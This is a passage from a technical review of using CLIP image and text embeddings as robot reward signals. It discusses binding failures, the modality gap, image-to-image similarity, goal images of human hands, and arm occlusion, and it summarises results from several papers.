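*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tests matching and encoding separately, using computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLEVR scenes contain simple coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR scenes contain animals with attributes such as "blue" or "grass". In PUG:SPAR, the attributes depend on whether the animal is on the left or the right. A model could exploit this shortcut, so the paper introduces a version without it, called PUG:SPARE.

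In one test, CLIP had to choose between two captions for each image, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". Both captions contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can't tell them apart. CLIP did little better than guessing.

Linear probes then showed what the embeddings contained. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of an embedding's numbers, while the encoder itself stays unchanged. Each probe learned to name the attribute of one object, for example the colour of the cube. The test scenes used combinations of object and attribute that were absent from the probe's training, so memorising combinations couldn't help. These are the shares of correct answers:

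| Scenes | CLIP's caption choice (chance 0.50) | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding | Chance for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Both encoders clearly keep the information that CLIP's caption choice fails to use.

Chance is too low a baseline for these probes, though. A probe that detected only which two colours were in the picture could pick one at random and be right about half the time. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. CLIP's 0.96 for images is still well above the control, but its advantage for text is smaller.

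As the number of objects in a scene grew, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while the text probes stayed above 0.8. A kitchen counter often holds more than two objects, so image embeddings may lose some of this detail in practice. They did better on a simpler task, in which Koishigarina and colleagues filled pictures with green spheres and red cubes and added a single red sphere to half of them. Every picture contained red objects and spheres, so a classifier had to detect the combination of colour and shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's comparison of the images with captions stayed at chance.

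The problem with word order matters for a robot when a goal involves several objects. "The microwave is open and the cabinet is closed" has the same words as "the cabinet is open and the microwave is closed", and "the red block is on the blue block" has the same words as "the blue block is on the red block". But a prompt like "open microwave" names only one object, so confusion about which word belongs to which object can't explain why such prompts failed in Franka Kitchen. A mismatch between the image and text directions for "open" could explain it, but the colour tests don't measure that.

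### A linear map that recovers some of the detail

If the two encoders store the same information in different directions, a fixed rotation or stretching of the text embeddings might line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues tried this with a matrix $A$, which they trained while leaving both encoders unchanged. The score becomes

$$S_A(x,\ell)=E_I(x)\cdot A\,E_T(\ell).$$

Training starts with $A$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the text embedding unchanged. It then adjusts $A$ so that correct captions score higher than other captions, including copies with the attributes swapped. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in the CLIP model used for these scenes.

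On the test images, the share of correct choices rose from 0.58 to 0.95 for CLEVR, from 0.53 to 0.97 for PUG:SPAR and from 0.50 to 0.94 for PUG:SPARE. The starting values differ slightly from the table's because they come from a separate evaluation. The map also helped with the harder task of finding the right caption among all captions in the dataset, where accuracy on PUG:SPARE rose from 0.06 to 0.90.

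Before the map was applied, the probe weights for reading attributes from images and those for reading them from text had cosine similarities of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 in the three sets of scenes, so the two encoders were storing the attributes in nearly perpendicular directions. Applying the map raised the similarities to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65. Its effect is much like swapping the last two numbers in the microwave example.

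On ordinary photographs, accuracy improved less for attributes than for relations and word order. With a map trained on captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.69 on a test of attributes and from 0.63 to 0.82 on a test of relations between objects. On two tests of word order, it rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and from 0.48 to 0.81. Recognition of single objects became slightly worse.

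A text reward could use such a map without any training on robot images, although the result would no longer be plain CLIP. The map may not help with a door's angle, because it learns the distinctions in its training captions, and swapping colours in those captions doesn't show the difference between "slightly open" and "wide open". On a test of spatial reasoning, the map did no better than CLIP until Koishigarina and colleagues added spatial examples to its training.

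### What captions leave out

CLIP's training does little to make the image and text encoders agree on details such as which object is which colour. For a photograph of a red cube and a blue sphere, the model has to score the correct caption above the others in the batch, which are usually about something else. The words "cube" and "sphere" may be enough for that. The model would need to use word order to reject a caption with the colours swapped, but a random batch seldom contains one.

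Captions also contain much less information than images. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it matches images to captions best by emphasising what captions usually mention, mainly objects, and giving less of the embedding to everything else. A caption for a photograph of a microwave probably includes the word "microwave" but rarely gives the angle of its door.

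To test this, Schrodi and colleagues generated pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other attributes. They kept the pictures the same and varied how many attributes the captions mentioned, but every caption named the digit. As the captions became more complete, the model's bias towards the digit decreased and its accuracy increased. When they changed which feature every caption mentioned, the model became biased towards that feature instead. The bias therefore comes from the captions, not from anything special about objects.

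The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention a feature when the picture shows it. How common a word is overall doesn't predict the bias, since words for attributes are more common than words for objects in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned internet images.

This also affects goal images, since they use the same image encoder. If an angle has only a small effect on the embedding, the robot's arm or a change in lighting can easily mask it. But when the goal image shows the same scene, most of the picture stays the same, so even a small difference can decide which frame ranks higher. The bias towards objects also doesn't rule out good performance on attributes. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear link between the strength of the bias and performance on attributes, and models that were better with objects tended to be better with attributes too.

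### Why the modality gap isn't enough to explain poor rankings

The modality gap is the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it on 5,000 captioned photographs, with every embedding scaled to length 1. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, while two perpendicular embeddings would be 1.41 apart.

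Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text embeddings to the start of training. A neural network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two such networks produce different cones. CLIP's low temperature then keeps the cones apart. When Liang and colleagues removed almost all of the gap before training, it grew back to about 0.75. Schrodi and colleagues give more weight to how much the captions describe. In their digit experiment, training closed even a large initial gap when the captions described everything that varied in the pictures. When they trained CLIP on real photographs with captions kept whole or cut to a half or a quarter, fuller captions gave a smaller gap. The two accounts are compatible because ordinary captions never describe everything in a picture.

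The gap might seem to explain why text prompts rank frames badly, but shifting every text embedding by the same amount need not change the ranking. Let $t$ be the embedding of the goal sentence and $\delta$ the constant offset between images and text. Then $v=t-\delta$ is the sentence's embedding with the gap removed. For two frames $x_a$ and $x_b$, both scaled to length 1, the difference in their scores is

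$$x_a\cdot t-x_b\cdot t=(x_a-x_b)\cdot v+(x_a-x_b)\cdot\delta.$$

If the offset is at right angles to the difference between the frames, the last term is zero, and ranking frames by $t$ gives the same order as ranking them by $v$. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the target, which is the same for every frame, so this scales the scores without changing their order.

Image classification doesn't need the right angle. It compares one image $x$ with several sentences, and for sentences $t_1$ and $t_2$ with the same offset,

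$$x\cdot t_1-x\cdot t_2=x\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The offset disappears regardless of its direction. A robot reward compares several frames with one sentence, so an offset that is harmless in classification could still distort the reward.

The offset may not be exactly at right angles to the differences between images. Schrodi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the gap perpendicular to the span of the embeddings, but their own measurements suggest that this can't be exact. A few dimensions account for most of the gap, and these vary a lot within one modality but hardly at all within the other. If a robot's frames differ along one of those dimensions, the offset will bias the reward towards some frames regardless of the text prompt.

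Even a small departure from a right angle could matter. If moving the arm changes the image embedding by 0.3, at 80 degrees to an offset of length 0.82, the score changes by $0.82\times0.3\times\cos 80^\circ\approx0.04$. The difference in score between a right and a wrong caption can be about that small.

Delta features remove this effect completely if the offset is constant. With $t_0$ for the starting sentence and $v_0=t_0-\delta$,

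$$t-t_0=(v+\delta)-(v_0+\delta)=v-v_0.$$

Goal-baseline regularization, which also uses the difference between two sentences, has the same advantage at full strength. The kitchen study used delta features for text and its scores were still close to random, so a constant gap can't explain them.

Attempts to correct the gap after training support this conclusion. Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings and improved accuracy slightly on five tasks, for example from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy improved with a wider gap on some tasks and a narrower one on others. A shift can't fix differences in how the two regions are arranged internally. Schrodi and colleagues compared which classes were neighbours among image embeddings and among text embeddings, using a measure that is 0 for identical orderings and 1 for reversed ones. On four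 of the five sets of classes they tested, CLIP scored about 0.50, the average for two unrelated orderings.

### Evidence against comparing images with CLIP

The probes show that the image embedding contains a detail, but they learn to pick out that detail and ignore the rest. A goal-image reward uses cosine similarity, which depends on the whole embedding. For example, suppose the wrong door angle moves an embedding by 0.1 from the goal and a different arm pose moves it by 0.3. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is $1-d^2/2$, where $d$ is the distance between them. A frame with the wrong angle and the right arm pose then scores 0.995, and a frame with the right angle and the wrong arm pose scores 0.955. The reward is higher for the frame with the wrong door angle, even if a probe could identify the angle correctly every time.

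CLIP's loss does not directly train similarities between images to be well scaled, and Mistretta and colleagues tested whether this causes problems. Their method, modality inversion, turns an image into something like a sentence. It starts with "a photo of" and an invented word, then adjusts the word's numerical representation until the text embedding is close to the image embedding. They then searched for similar images using this text embedding instead of the original image embedding.

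The conversion raised mean average precision for each of the five models tested, by an average of between 2 and 3.3 points across 15 datasets. This score would be 100 if every image of the right kind ranked above all the others. Results didn't improve on a few datasets, and they got worse on the satellite images in EuroSAT for four of the five models.

Mistretta and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using a task that already compares images with text: classifying an image by comparing it with class names. When they replaced the image with its converted version, so that text was compared with text, average accuracy fell for every model, by between 2 and 9 points. Because the converted embeddings helped in one task and hurt in the other, the benefit seems to come from comparing an image with text, not from better information in the converted embedding.

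Two further checks fit their explanation. SLIP, which is also trained to bring altered copies of the same image together, gained almost nothing from the conversion. And after Mistretta and colleagues closed the gap by fine-tuning CLIP at a high temperature, the conversion made retrieval worse. But closing the gap this way doesn't solve the problem, because the ordinary image-to-image result was 27.0, compared with 39.3 after the same fine-tuning at CLIP's normal temperature.

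A robot could use modality inversion with fairly little computation. Converting an image takes almost two seconds, but the goal image needs converting only once, and the robot's frames don't need converting at all. It is unclear whether one invented word can represent the angle of a door.

Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCLIP*, explain the problem through the last step of each encoder. That step multiplies the encoder's features by a matrix, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text, to place them in the shared space. If $f$ and $h$ are the features of two images and $q$ those of a sentence, the top lines of the two cosine formulas are

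$$f^\top(W_I^\top W_T)\,q\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^\top(W_I^\top W_I)\,h.$$

Training uses the matrix product on the left to bring an image's embedding closer to its caption's. The product on the right appears in the training updates only when an image is paired with itself, where it controls the embedding's length. No update uses it to bring the embeddings of two different images closer together.

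Magistri and colleagues then split the image-text product into directions and measured how strongly each one stretched the features. Directions that stretched them very strongly or very weakly seemed to describe only one modality. With one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, removing those directions raised the average image retrieval score from 46.3 to 52.8, compared with 49.4 for modality inversion. The removal added no time per image, but it made comparisons between images and text worse. The method needs no training, but Magistri and colleagues used labelled photographs of objects to choose how many directions to remove.

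Their results also show that image comparison can be more accurate than text comparison even without this correction. They classified photographs in ten datasets by comparing each one with class names or with the average embedding of all the training images in each class. With ViT-B/16, accuracy was 65.1 per cent using class names and 77.4 per cent using average embeddings. The average embeddings drew on far more information than the names, but names were still more accurate for pets and food. Using average embeddings is roughly like giving a robot a large collection of goal images instead of a prompt.

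### Whether the missing image training matters to a robot

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, argue that image similarities are less free than the loss suggests. One shared caption leaves the angle between two photographs open, but many captions together can fix it. If embeddings have $d$ numbers, take $d$ sentences whose embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Put their embeddings in the rows of a matrix $T$, and let $s$ list an image's similarities to them. Then

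$$Tx=s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=T^{-1}s.$$

The similarities to text determine the image embedding $x$, and once two images have known embeddings, their similarity to each other is known too.

Similarities to enough different sentences do determine an image embedding, but when the sentences are close in meaning, small errors in the similarities become large errors in the embedding. For example, in two dimensions, two similar sentences might have embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0.995,0.1)$. If an image's similarities to them are $s_1$ and $s_2$, its second coordinate is $(s_2-0.995\,s_1)/0.1$, so an error of 0.01 in one similarity becomes an error of about 0.1 in the coordinate. If captions rarely distinguish one door angle from another, training may also only loosely constrain the part of the image embedding that represents the angle.

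Herzog and Wang's experiments pose a stronger challenge. On a simple set of dog and cat photographs, CLIP's mean average precision was 99.3 with text queries and 87.1 with image queries. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn by comparing images, scored even lower with image queries, at 81.8 and 84.3. This is evidence against the earlier view that such gaps arise because CLIP's training doesn't compare images with each other. Herzog and Wang attribute the lower scores to ambiguity in image queries. A photograph of a cat on a sofa resembles both a dog on a sofa and a cat in a garden, and nothing in the query indicates that the animal is what matters.

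More examples reduce this ambiguity. When Herzog and Wang classified images using only other images, CLIP's average accuracy over 11 datasets was 43.4 per cent with one example per class and 73.5 per cent with the average of sixteen. With sixteen, SigLIP, a related model that also learns only from image-text pairs, reached 82.5 per cent, and DINOv2 reached 78.2. The models had different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, but SigLIP's result shows that training without image comparisons can still produce embeddings that work well for comparing images.

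Herzog and Wang offer another explanation for the gains from modality inversion. Forcing an image into a single word may remove everything except its main subject, which is what most retrieval tests check. They produced a similar effect without converting anything to text. They found the main directions in which the text embeddings of ImageNet class names varied, then compared images only along those directions. With CLIP ViT-L/14, this raised average retrieval from 53.7 to 61.3, compared with 57.0 for modality inversion.

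The same projection made results worse when retrieval depended on something other than the main subject. On photographs taken from cars, retrieval by weather fell by 2.3 points and retrieval by time of day by 1.0. The projection could cause the same problem in robotics, because the angle of a door is more like the weather in a street scene than like the difference between a cat and a dog. Every frame from the robot may show the same microwave, so removing everything except "microwave" would remove the information that distinguishes the goal. Modality inversion and IsoCLIP could have the same drawback, since their tests mostly concern kinds of objects and scenes.

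Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly rule out problems caused by the missing image comparisons. But the ambiguity they describe should be much smaller for a goal image from the same scene than in a search through unrelated photographs, because the kitchen and camera stay the same.

### Position, pose and open or closed states

An image embedding can hold much that a few words don't express. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) found this by rebuilding image embeddings from the embeddings of common words. Its vocabulary had 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and it recommends using about 10 to 30 of these per image. Before rebuilding, the method subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding, which removes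 a constant gap between the two types.

The rebuilt embeddings classified images almost as well as the originals but had low cosine similarity to them. Much of each original embedding was therefore not needed to classify the image. Bhalla and colleagues call this remainder non-semantic and give camera orientation and lighting as examples. For a robot, the remainder could include a useful door angle or a distracting shadow, and the experiment doesn't show which.

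Another of their tests has some bearing on position. They placed one picture in the top left corner of a blank image and another in the bottom right, then tried to rebuild the embedding of the combined image from the embeddings of the two pictures. The best weights were close to a half each, and the rebuilt embedding had an average cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the real one. An equal average would stay the same if the pictures swapped places, so any record of which picture was where must lie mostly in the part of the real embedding that the average doesn't reproduce.

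The image embedding may well encode position in a form that is hard to match with a sentence. Mahmoudieh and colleagues reported that frozen CLIP failed on block arrangements, but they compared images only with text, so their result doesn't settle whether the embedding encodes position. The kitchen scores are more direct evidence about open doors and turned knobs, but they don't distinguish a door open 20 degrees from one open 90, and the arm's pose may have improved them.

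A direct test for the microwave would train a linear probe to predict the door angle from CLIP's image embeddings, using frames with known angles and the arm in many different poses. If the probe fails, that would suggest that the image encoder lost the angle or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. If the probe succeeds and a goal image ranks the frames correctly but a precise sentence doesn't, the problem is in the text encoder or in how text embeddings are matched to image embeddings. A probe on the text embeddings could then show which. If the probe succeeds but the goal image ranks the frames incorrectly, the image embeddings contain the angle, but other differences between the frames outweigh it.

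## Goal images from other scenes and of human hands

A goal image from another scene keeps much of its advantage over text, at least if the robot's camera always shows the same room. In the simulated kitchen, CLIP had a top-25 success rate of 61 per cent with internet photographs, compared with 91 with same-scene images and 10 with text. But when Cui and colleagues ranked frames from hand-held videos of many different places, CLIP did hardly better than chance, while ResNet50 and MoCo did well. Nobody seems to have published a test that uses a still picture of human hands as the CLIP target for a robot. The closest experiments use whole videos, other encoders, or policies trained on footage of both people and robots.

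### What another scene changes

An internet photograph of an open microwave shows a different model from the robot's, in a different kitchen and from a different angle, and may show a hand on the door where the robot's gripper would be. Delta features cancel the background best when the goal image and the starting image show the same kitchen, as when a user photographs one microwave both closed and open. Internet photographs of closed and open microwaves usually come from different kitchens, so part of the background remains.

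The subtraction also can't make the change in the robot's view match the change in the photographs. For example, a microwave door swings sideways, while an oven door folds down. Even the same door looks different when it opens towards the camera than when it opens across the view, which may be why Cui and colleagues' scores changed with the viewpoint.

A hand distorts the target change if it is absent from the first picture and present in the second. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which measure how open the door looks, how much of a human hand is in view, and how much of a gripper is in view. If the person's second picture shows a hand holding the door open, the target change is $(2,2,0)$. The table gives the cosine for three outcomes, first assuming that the encoder represents a gripper as nothing like a hand, then assuming that it represents a gripper as partly like one.

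| Robot's outcome (invented) | Gripper unlike a hand | Gripper partly like a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper at the door, door closed | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Door open, gripper holding it | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Door open, arm withdrawn | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the encoder gives the human hand in the goal image and the robot's gripper dissimilar embeddings, the robot loses reward by keeping its gripper in view. If the embeddings are partly similar, the robot gets a reward of 0.50 just for reaching the door. That reward could help it find the handle, but it could also teach it to stop there.

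The user can keep their hand out of the second picture by stepping back before taking it, which makes it an ordinary goal image from another scene. In existing videos, the hand is often still on the object when the clip ends, so there may be no frame that shows the result without it. *ImMimic* (2025), which trains robots on human videos, notes that filming in the robot's workspace reduces differences in the background but leaves the difference in appearance between hand and robot.

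### Ranking hand-held videos of people

Cui and colleagues ran their real-video test on clips from Something-Something V2 in which people open doors, drawers, boxes, fridges, laptops, washing machines and ovens. They took each goal's frames from one clip, ranked the frames in the dataset by delta features and cosine similarity, and repeated this ten times with a different goal clip each time. In a second version, the goal frames were computer renderings of similar objects.

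These are the average top-25 success rates over the seven kinds of object (%):

| Encoder | Real goal frames, one kind of object | Real goal frames, all kinds mixed | Rendered goal frames, one kind | Rendered goal frames, all kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.1 | 6.0 | 48.9 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 89.7 | 49.1 | 52.0 | 23.6 |
| MoCo | 89.6 | 54.7 | 63.9 | 28.6 |

Although CLIP scored 47.1 per cent, Cui and colleagues describe its results with real goal frames as only marginally better than random guessing. The random rate seems to be around 44 per cent, because CLIP always scored between 44 and 49 per cent in the four conditions with one kind of object (two of them not in the table), whatever the target. If 44 per cent of those frames show an open object, and the seven kinds contribute equally to the mixed dataset, a random pick there would be right about $44/7\approx6.3$ per cent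 of the time. CLIP scored 6.0 and 5.4 per cent on the mixed dataset, while ResNet50 scored 49.1 per cent, nearly eight times the estimated random rate.

ResNet50 and MoCo had high average scores in some conditions, but their results varied widely between objects. In the mixed dataset, both scored 100 per cent on fridges and more than 90 on laptops, but ResNet50 scored zero on boxes and MoCo scored zero on doors. Their averages also depended on a condition that Cui and colleagues label DGSD and don't explain. Under DGSD, ResNet50 fell from 89.7 to 52.0 per cent and MoCo from 89.6 to 51.0, both close to the estimated random rate. In the kitchen, scores for same-scene goal images also fell sharply under DGSD.

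It is also unclear whether the ranked frames included some from the clip that supplied the goal image. If they did, ResNet50 and MoCo may have succeeded partly by retrieving frames from that clip, which would make this partly a same-scene test. A list of the clips behind each top 25 would show whether this happened.

### Why CLIP went from best to worst

Something about the new test must have hurt CLIP. Its training never compares two images, but that can't fully explain the result, because CLIP had the same training in the kitchen, where it beat both other encoders with internet photographs as goals.

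One difference is that all the frames in the kitchen came from the same room. As a rough model, treat a frame's embedding as the sum of $b_k$, for the background in room $k$, and $s_t$, for the object as the camera sees it. Write $w=E_I(g)-E_I(g_0)$ for the target change, and use a plain dot product in place of the cosine to keep the algebra short. The frame then scores

$$\big(b_k+s_t-E_I(x_0)\big)\cdot w=b_k\cdot w+s_t\cdot w-E_I(x_0)\cdot w.$$

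The last term is the same for every frame if all the frames share one starting image. In the kitchen, the first term is also the same for every frame, so only the state of the object affects how the frames rank. In the hand-held videos, the first term changes from clip to clip, so a frame whose room happens to match the target change can outrank a frame in which the fridge is open.

In their test, Cui and colleagues choose a starting image $x_0$, rank the whole dataset relative to it, and average over several starting images. Subtracting the features of an image of one person's closed fridge from those of a frame showing someone else's open fridge doesn't remove the second kitchen. If they also tested the videos this way, delta features lost most of their benefit there.

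Their action-selection test helps check this because it subtracts each clip's own first frame. CLIP scored 74 per cent with real goal frames and all seven kinds of object mixed, close to ResNet50's 79 per cent. The test didn't include MoCo. CLIP scored 100 per cent on fridges, laptops and ovens, but only 28 per cent on boxes. Some of the improvement must come from looser scoring, because action selection also accepts equivalent actions and every clip in the dataset shows something opening. Still, CLIP evidently can match one person's fridge opening with another's when the subtraction removes each clip's own background.

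Cui and colleagues don't explain why different rooms hurt CLIP so much more than ResNet50 and MoCo, though they expect that training on internet-scale video would help. More of CLIP's embedding may represent things that captions mention, such as people and kinds of room, so that changing the room affects the embedding much more than changing the state of the door. This is a guess at best, because ResNet50 learned from object labels and should have a similar bias.

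The kitchen results are probably the better guide for a robot with a fixed camera, because it compares frames from a single room and a delta reward subtracts the robot's own first frame. The hand-held videos suggest possible problems for robots whose cameras move during the task, because the first frame may then show a different part of the room.

### Rendered goal images

Rendered goal images are attractive because they require no real object or completed task. Cui and colleagues took 3D models from an online collection and simulated the objects opening to match the video clips. For one kind of object, switching from real to rendered goal frames lowered ResNet50's score by 38 percentage points and MoCo's by 26. CLIP performed at about chance level with both.

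With all kinds mixed, the results depend heavily on laptops, where ResNet50 scored 97 per cent and MoCo 92. On the other six kinds, ResNet50 averaged 11 per cent and MoCo 18. Both dropped from 100 per cent to zero on fridges. Laptops may be easy to render, since most look alike and have few reflective surfaces.

Action selection shows what happens when the rendering is on one side only (success in %):

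| Target | Frames to search | CLIP | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74 | 79 |
| Rendered | Rendered | 54 | 76 |
| Rendered | Real | 33 | 58 |
| Real | Rendered | 17 | 24 |

Both encoders scored lower when matching one kind of picture to the other, in either direction. The last row is especially relevant to robots because its target is a video of a person, while the rendered frames apparently contain only the moving object. CLIP did badly, and so did ResNet50, except for a score of 93 per cent on laptops. The missing hand may not be the reason, because the texture, lighting and background also changed.

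### Human videos as targets for a robot

The hand-held videos can't measure how well a picture of human hands would work as a goal image for a robot's reward, because people appear in both the goals and the frames to be ranked, while a robot's camera shows a gripper. The result could overstate the problem, since frames from a fixed camera are easier to rank, or understate it, since a hand looks more like another hand than like a gripper.

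Cui and colleagues came somewhat closer with furniture assembly. They combined real videos of people assembling tables with recordings from an assembly simulator, to represent an agent that learns from human recordings and has its own experience in simulation. Part of the rise in CLIP's scores towards the final goal is expected, because the finished table contains all the earlier stages. They plotted the scores without a success rate and don't say whether hands were visible in the goal frames.

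Sontakke and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot arm for matching videos of hands, although their RoboCLIP method uses the S3D video encoder rather than CLIP. They took two animated clips from stock image libraries, one of a hand pushing a red button and one of a hand opening a green drawer. They filmed the third video on a phone, showing a person opening a fridge in their lab's kitchen. The three clips served as targets for the MetaWorld tasks of pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door, respectively. The robot first trained on similarity to the clip and then continued with the task's true reward.

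After the first stage, the robot performed two to three times as well as agents trained with GAIL and AIRL. Sontakke and colleagues give the results for each task as learning curves, not success rates. They expected S3D to handle the change of actor because its training videos contain many different people, camera angles and backgrounds. The human clip resembles those videos, while footage of the simulated robot is unlike them.

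The fridge result is impressive because a lab kitchen shares very little with a simulated door. The two animated clips are an easier test because their red button and green drawer match the colours of the simulated objects, so S3D could have used colour as well as movement. The experiments also didn't test the wrong clip, so they can't rule out that any video of a hand reaching for something would have pushed the robot towards the nearest object.

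These experiments also can't show how much the change of scene reduced performance, because Sontakke and colleagues didn't use same-scene videos as targets for the same three tasks. They mention that in harder tasks, policies trained on out-of-scene videos or text sometimes reached the object but then failed to finish. The reward in the invented example with the partly hand-like gripper would produce this behaviour, but so would any reward that identifies the right object and little else.

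None of this applies directly to CLIP and a still image. A robot can reproduce a hand's movement with a gripper, but a single frame doesn't show movement. It shows only the hand, the drawer and their positions, so the hand, which differs from the gripper, makes up a larger share of what the encoder has to compare.

### When the hand or arm hides the object

A hand can also cover what the goal image is supposed to show. Cui and colleagues found the same problem with robot arms when they plotted delta scores for real recordings of six tasks: opening a microwave, a cabinet, an oven, a drawer, and the top and bottom doors of a fridge. The arm disturbed the scores by blocking the view of the object. The researchers tested all three encoders on these recordings and treat the problem as a general limitation of the method rather than a weakness of CLIP.

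Delta features can't correct this, because the arm usually isn't in front of the object in the first frame. A gripper also has to cover part of the handle to pull it, so the score may fall just as the robot starts to make progress. A robot trained on such a reward could learn to avoid touching the door.

*UniLatent* (2026) points out that the same movement command produces different silhouettes and hides different parts of the scene on different robots. Changing the gripper can also change what is hidden, so a goal image taken in the same scene with the old gripper may match less well after an upgrade.

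Cui and colleagues suggest using software to find the arm in the image and fill in what lies behind it. *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) does this for human hands. It splits a first-person video into a representation of the hand and a version of the scene from which a generative video model has removed the hand. It keeps the hand representation because how a hand approaches and grips an object is also useful for learning, including as a source of reward.

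This would turn a goal image of a hand opening a microwave into an image of an open microwave, and it would have to be done only once. Editing the robot's own frames is riskier because the model has to predict what the arm is hiding. If it paints an open door where the real one is closed, the robot gets a false reward. A second camera on the other side of the arm would be a safer way to get the missing view. Another option is to score only frames in which the arm has withdrawn, but then the robot gets no feedback while it is working.

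### Crossing from hand to gripper by training

Most recent work on learning from people uses training to reduce the difference between human hands and robot grippers. These methods generally train or condition a policy rather than compute CLIP rewards, but they give some idea of which differences matter.

*LACE* (2026) states the requirement clearly. If $f$ is the image encoder, $o^H$ a view of a human hand and $o^R$ the corresponding view of a robot hand, then

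$$f(o^H)\approx f(o^R).$$

*LACE* fine-tunes its encoder to match human and robot views, because a policy trained on human views doesn't transfer directly to robot views. A raw CLIP reward with a picture of hands as its goal image would need the same match without any training for it. Delta features need a little less, since only the changes have to match. Even with training, some difference can remain. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026), an added training objective reduced a normalised measure of the distance between human and robot data inside the model from 3.81 to 1.53.

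Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of the scene and the hand separately in *Wh0*. They generated 50,000 videos of human hands handling objects, placed in images of the robot's own workspace. In some frames, they used an image editor to replace the human hand with a robot hand in the same pose. They trained a policy on these videos and 400 real robot demonstrations, then tested it on 18 tasks it hadn't been trained on. The table also gives the distance between the predicted hand position and the object (smaller is better).

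| Training data | Distance, human hand in view (cm) | Distance, robot hand in view (cm) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 16.2 | 16.2 | 8.3 |
| With generated videos | 10.6 | 9.6 | 38.9 |
| Same, without robot-hand editing | 10.2 | 13.8 | 34.7 |
| Same, without matching the scene | 14.9 | 14.3 | 20.0 |

Without the edited hands, the policy was as accurate as before when it saw a human hand and clearly less accurate when it saw a robot hand. The encoder's reaction to the hand is therefore a real problem, but a mismatched scene lowered task success more, by 19 points compared with 4. The success rates have spreads of 18 to 25 points, so the 4-point difference could be chance. The edited frames also made up only 4 per cent of each training batch, and all versions learned from real robot demonstrations. CLIP has no such demonstrations to learn from, so the hand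 could matter more to a CLIP reward than it did here.

*HumanEgo* (2026) makes a similar edit by painting out the person's arm and drawing a virtual gripper in its place. A user could do the same to a goal image before giving it to CLIP. This would remove the most obvious mismatch with little effort, as long as the drawn gripper resembles the real one.

*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than VIP and LIV, comes closest to showing a robot following a still picture of human hands. Its policy takes a goal image as an input and was trained on about 14,600 hours of robot data and 45,900 hours of first-person human video, then on demonstrations of the test tasks. It was then tested with goal images that had human hands in view. One pair showed a brown notebook in the leftmost or rightmost slot of a rack, and another showed a covered mug beside a monitor or a file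 rack. The robot followed the picture in each case, with no change to the policy's parameters.

These goals depend on position, which Cui and colleagues say their CLIP scores cannot specify. But the evidence is two pairs of examples, with no success rate. The policy had also already learned to file notebooks and move mugs, so the image was needed only to select the destination. Providing a reward is harder, because the reward must rank everything an untrained robot might do, including all the ways it could fail.

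Adding human video to the robot training data did improve the policy more generally, raising the average success rate from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent in a separate test on 20 real tasks without task-specific training. That test didn't compare human with robot goal images.

*Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) hides the gripper instead of replacing it. The system uses the robot's known shape and joint positions to calculate which part of the wrist camera's image the gripper covers. It then masks any of the image encoder's 256 patches that are more than half covered, so the encoder ignores them. The policy was trained only on recordings of one two-fingered gripper. On a five-fingered robot hand, it averaged 81.8 per cent of full task progress, compared with 54.4 per cent for a policy without the mask. The two policies did about equally well on the original gripper.

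The same mask could hide the arm from CLIP, and the user would need to draw only one more mask to hide a human hand in the goal image. However, CLIP was not trained on images with such gaps. Piseno and colleagues varied the mask's shape during training, and without that variation, progress with the five-fingered hand dropped to 65.1 per cent. They also mounted the camera so that the fingers appeared roughly where the old gripper had been, and used the hand like a gripper with two tips. Masking can also hide part of an object near the fingers, and a reward may depend on that part to detect success.

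Rewards can also track the object's motion, which avoids comparing hands with grippers. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on human videos to predict how points on the object should move. Using this reward, a real robot improved at its task with ten demonstrations and an hour of practice. The reward did significantly better than earlier ones based on the time remaining to the goal, which is the idea behind VIP. A drawer's front moves in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper pulls it, so a target based on object motion should transfer from hand to gripper better than one based on the appearance of a single frame.

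## Goal images generated from text

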